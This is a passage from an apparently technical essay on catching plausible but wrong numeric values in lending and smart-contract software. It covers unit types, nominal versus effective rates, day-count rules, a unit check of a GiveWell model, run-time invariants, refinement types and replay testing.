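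Percent and basis points are scales for pure numbers, and some libraries treat them as units. With Aurora's Au library, a programmer can write `unos(0.75).as(percent)` without having to remember whether to multiply or divide by 100. But when all the units in a calculation cancel, Au returns a plain number, because that is what users expect. A fee in dollars divided by a loan in dollars therefore has no label, and any field that takes a plain number will accept it. A library can also name different kinds of pure numbers. For example, mp-units' *Dimensionless Quantities* cites ISO's separate quantities for the number of revolutions and the number of turns in a coil.

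The monthly and yearly rates have units. A rate of 12% per year, divided by 12 months per year, gives 0.01 per month. Ordinary unit types can check this conversion, but they then reject the payment formula because `1 + r` adds a pure number to a rate per month. The formula omits the compounding period, which is 1 when measured in months. Writing `1 + r * period`, with a period of one month, makes the units consistent.

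Units can't separate nominal from effective rates, because both are per year. At a *nominal* rate of 12% compounded monthly, a debt of $100 grows by 1% twelve times and reaches $112.68 after a year. The *effective* rate, which includes interest on interest, is therefore 12.68%. A program that treats the contract's 12% as an effective rate looks for the monthly rate that turns $100 into exactly $112, which is 0.949%. In F#, the two can have separate labels:

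```
type YearlyRate =
  | Nominal of float      // compounded monthly
  | Effective of float

let monthly rate =
  match rate with
  | Nominal r   -> r / 12.0
  | Effective r -> (1.0 + r) ** (1.0 / 12.0) - 1.0
```

Anyone who enters a rate now has to say which kind it is, and the program picks the right conversion. This label is the most valuable in the example because the mistake it prevents is so hard to see. The wrong conversion makes each monthly payment only $3.08 too low, but over five years that costs the lender about $185 per loan, or $18.5 million on 100,000 loans.

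### Prices, contracts and policies

A week-old price still has the right unit and meaning. A type can require every price to carry a timestamp so the program can check its age, but someone still has to decide how old is too old. An hour-old price is fine for a monthly report but may be dangerous for a service that liquidates loans.

Interest for part of a year depends on how the contract counts days. Suppose a borrower owes simple interest at 12% on $10,000 from 31 January to 31 March 2026. Three common rules give three different amounts:

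| Rule | Days counted | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Actual days, 365-day year | 59 | $193.97 |
| Actual days, 360-day year | 59 | $196.67 |
| 30-day months, 360-day year | 60 | $200.00 |

Wrapper types can stop a program from counting days by one rule and dividing by the year length of another. But if the program consistently uses a different rule from the one in the borrower's contract, the types won't conflict, so the type checker won't catch the error.

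Policy choices are even harder to express in a type. Suppose the lending service's risk committee decides that customers may borrow up to 0.7 of the value of their deposit, but the configuration contains 0.8. A customer with a $10,000 deposit can now borrow $8,000 instead of $7,000. If the deposit's value then falls to $7,500, it would cover a $7,000 loan but not an $8,000 one. Both limits are plausible, and other lenders may well use 0.8. A type called `ApprovedLimit` wouldn't help, because the engineer or AI system that enters 0.8 would give it that type too. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the setting with the committee's decision.

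### A unit check on GiveWell's model

An unusually well-documented attempt to check a GiveWell spreadsheet model shows what units can and can't reveal. GiveWell recommends charities, and it uses the model to estimate how much good GiveDirectly does by giving cash to poor households. The model assumes that a household spends part of the money, invests the rest, earns a return for some years and then gets some of the investment back.

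The forum post *Type Checking GiveWell’s GiveDirectly Cost Effective Analysis* in effect applies Kennedy's scaling test by changing the units in the spreadsheet and checking whether the final value changes. The value changed with the unit of time, but not with the units of money, households or people.

The model had added an amount of money to an amount per year. Suppose a household normally consumes $730 a year and spends $365 of its grant. With time measured in years, the sum is 730 + 365, so consumption is 1.5 times its normal level. With time measured in days, normal consumption is $2, the sum is 2 + 365, and consumption appears to be 183.5 times normal. The model left out the time over which the household spends the money and the equivalent time for the money that comes back from the investment, which had the same effect as setting both to one year.

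The author considered one year a fair assumption, and writing it into the model explicitly didn't change the estimate. The two hidden assumptions the check found are still worth questioning, because the model measures wellbeing by the logarithm of consumption. In the illustration, spending the $365 over a year adds ln 1.5, or 0.41, to wellbeing. Spending it over six months doubles consumption for half a year, which adds ½ · ln 2, or 0.35, about 15% less.

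With yearly compounding, the author also couldn't work out the units of the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits, and so switched to continuous compounding. At a discount rate of 4%, the switch makes the present value about 2% larger. The author could have kept yearly compounding by including the compounding period that was missing from the loan formula.

*Pedant, a type checker for Cost Effectiveness Analysis* (SamNolan, 2022) describes a small language that the same author then built to do the check automatically. Pedant reports that it can't add the two amounts in the GiveDirectly model, and the user has to supply the missing time to clear the error.

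The post also lists two mistakes in GiveWell's arithmetic that a dimension checker would accept, because all the factors involved are pure numbers. The spreadsheet added percentage adjustments that it should have multiplied. Cuts of 10% and 20% leave 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, but adding them leaves 70%. The spreadsheet also calculated two first-year increases in consumption separately and then combined them. If the household above also earns $73 from its investment that year, the model gets 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 times normal consumption, but the correct figure is (730 + 365 + 73) / 730 = 1.6.

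SamNolan acknowledges that most of the important decisions in such a model concern its parameter values, and that Pedant doesn't help with those decisions. GiveWell and others also told him that the tool was too technical for beginners.

### Limits on size and change

The simplest way to catch a bad value of the right type is to limit its size. In the loan example, a rule that monthly rates must be between 0.2% and 3% catches four of the five mistakes without any unit types. It misses the fifth, the confusion of nominal and effective rates, because 0.949% is within that range.

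Smart contracts provide the best measurements of such limits, because blockchains keep a public record of every transaction. A contract can test a condition each time it runs and cancel the whole transaction if the condition fails. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 kinds of run-time check on 42 contracts that were hit by 27 attacks. The researchers used their tool, Trace2Inv, to derive the limits from the first 70% of each contract's transactions. They then counted how many attacks and how many legitimate transactions the checks would have blocked in the remaining 30%.

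| Check | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Legitimate transactions refused, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Price stays within its past range, with a 20% margin | 5 | 22.3% |
| Price moves no further at once than it did in the past | 4 | 4.6% |
| No number that affects a payment exceeds its past maximum | 18 | 1.6% |
| No withdrawal exceeds the past maximum | 17 | 0.4% |
| Best combination for blocking attacks | 23 | 3.99% |
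| Best combination with under 1% refused | 20 | 0.28% |

The study's abstract mentions 23 blocked attacks and a refusal rate of 0.28% in the same sentence, but no combination achieved both.

The price checks look weak partly because they applied to only 11 of the 42 contracts. The range check protected seven of those 11, but it had a high refusal rate because its limits go out of date. Suppose ether has traded between $1,500 and $2,500, so the check accepts anything from $1,200 to $3,000. If normal trading then raises the price to $3,100, the contract refuses every transaction until somebody updates the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring and adjusting such limits. A limit on sudden changes goes out of date more slowly because it compares each price with the previous one.

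These figures measure protection against thieves, so they don't show what share of wrong values the checks would catch. The 27 attacks include cases of stolen keys, and some of the most effective checks don't look at values. Both combinations in the table refuse calls from another contract, because most attackers need a program of their own to carry out a complicated theft. Chen and colleagues expected a later Ethereum upgrade to make that check easy to bypass. Attackers can also adapt to a check, unlike honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues judged that attackers who knew about the limit on numbers affecting payments could have got around it in six of the 18 cases.

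A loose price limit works well against configuration errors when the resulting price is absurd, as both of Moonwell's false prices were, but not when the error is as small as Aave's. A limit on sudden changes would have caught the cbETH error only if the service had kept the old price for comparison when it switched feeds.

Refusing a price can also do harm, because a lending service that rejects a true price during a crash can't liquidate loans when it most needs to. Teams should decide in advance what happens after a refusal, for example whether to stop only new loans or all activity.

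### Types with a condition on the value

A *refinement type* adds a condition to an ordinary type, such as "a number greater than 0 and at most 0.7". The compiler tries to prove that the condition holds for every value the program could compute, whereas a test tries only a few values. Tan, Mariano and colleagues (2022), in *SolType*, built such a system for smart contracts. In their main example, a contract stores a total supply of tokens, `tot`, and a table of each user's balance, `bals`. The programmer adds one condition:

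```
mapping(address => uint) /* { sum(v) <= tot } */ bals;
```

The sum of the balances may never exceed the total. When the contract creates 50 new tokens, it adds 50 to the total and 50 to one user's balance, so the condition still holds. When one user pays another, the sum of the balances stays the same. The checker can verify both steps for any amount.

The purpose is to prevent overflow, in which a whole number becomes too large for its storage and wraps around to a small one. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 attack on the token BeautyChain. The attacker instructed the contract to pay 2²⁵⁵ units to each of two recipients. The total, 2²⁵⁶, wrapped around to zero, so the attacker passed the contract's balance check. In SolType's example, no balance is larger than the total, so no balance can wrap around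 as long as the total doesn't.

Many smart contracts guard against overflow by testing every addition as they run, which costs money on a blockchain. In 120 contracts, Tan and colleagues counted 853 such tests that could never fail, and their tool proved 736 of them (86%) unnecessary without a programmer's help. About 20% of the tool's warnings were false alarms, or 16% when people wrote the main conditions by hand.

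Those results concern overflow, but conditions that relate several values could also catch business mistakes. In the Tracer bug that ScType caught, the contract credited 2.02 WETH for a payment worth 2 WETH. A condition requiring the payout and fee to add up to the payment's value would rule that out, without labels for "fee" and "balance".

Someone still has to choose the limit in a refinement type, though. The condition "at most 0.7" rejects a collateral limit of 0.8, but "at most 1" accepts it. As with labels, it helps if the condition and the value have different authors. The compiler can't check a value that comes from a configuration file, so the program still has to test it when it loads the file.

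### Comparing with an independent source

Comparing a value with a second source can catch a plausible error if the second source doesn't contain the same mistake. The lender can compare its calculated payment with the payment printed in the customer's contract, which would reveal even the $3.08 difference. A script can compare the collateral limit with a file that only the risk committee can change. The values in each comparison should match exactly, so these checks need no tolerance and should rarely raise a false alarm.

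Prices are harder to check because two reliable sources seldom agree exactly. Bobadilla and colleagues wrote a check for Inverse Finance, a lending service that lost $1.26 million after an attacker manipulated a price. The check stops the attack by rejecting any price more than 10% away from a value supplied by Curve, the exchange behind the token. But of the 49 earlier price readings the researchers collected, the stricter contract handled 41 differently, and in 33 of those the 10% rule directly rejected a legitimate reading during ordinary market movements. The researchers suggest a wider band that adapts to volatility.

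The same study illustrates how much expertise these checks require. Two researchers spent up to eight hours on each contract, reading its code and accounts of the attack, so they already knew what had gone wrong. They found a working check for 28 of the 53 attacks they tried, so the paper's "28/28" excludes the 25 for which they found none. Three automatic tools together reproduced two of the 28 checks, although the comparison counted only exact matches.

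### Trial runs on live data

A team can test a change on real data before release. Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 past transactions to find out whether their checks would disturb honest users. For each transaction, their tool copies the blockchain as it stood just beforehand, swaps in the modified contract and runs the transaction again. It then compares whether the transaction succeeded, which other contracts it called and what values it stored. The tool also replays the unmodified contract so that the researchers can tell an effect of the change from a fault in the replay.

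Overall, 98.3% of the transactions came out the same, but two contracts supplied 93% of all transactions, and the rate varied widely between contracts. At Inverse Finance, only seven of 49 came out the same. Some differences were real violations rather than false alarms. On the exchange Nimbus, the new check affected 466 of 862 past transactions, and nearly all of these were trades by ordinary users that had broken the exchange's own pricing rule without anyone stopping them.

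The same method suits configuration changes. Before a vote, a service like Moonwell could load the proposed settings into a copy of the live system, read the price in every market and list the old and new values side by side. A cbETH price that drops from about $2,200 to $1.12 would stand out even to someone unfamiliar with price feeds. The service could also automatically block the release if any price moves by more than a few percent.

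The comparison can be much stricter for calculations that should stay the same. A lender could recalculate last month's payments with the new version of its software. If thousands of payments fall by 1.4%, the confusion of nominal and effective rates is obvious, because no existing payment should have changed. This is probably the easiest protection against plausible errors in AI-written changes, since nobody has to predict the mistake or label any numbers.

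A trial run compares the new version with the old one, so it won't find an error that both contain. A new product has no history to replay, and six of the 28 contracts in the study had none either. When a policy changes, the results should differ, and somebody has to judge whether they differ in the right way. If the collateral limit were raised from 0.7 to 0.8 by mistake, the trial run would list the same newly permitted loans that the committee would expect if it had chosen 0.8. A trial run also can't anticipate a feed that works on the day of release and fails later, as Moonwell's did in November 2025. A service that depends on outside prices therefore also needs to check every reading against a limit.
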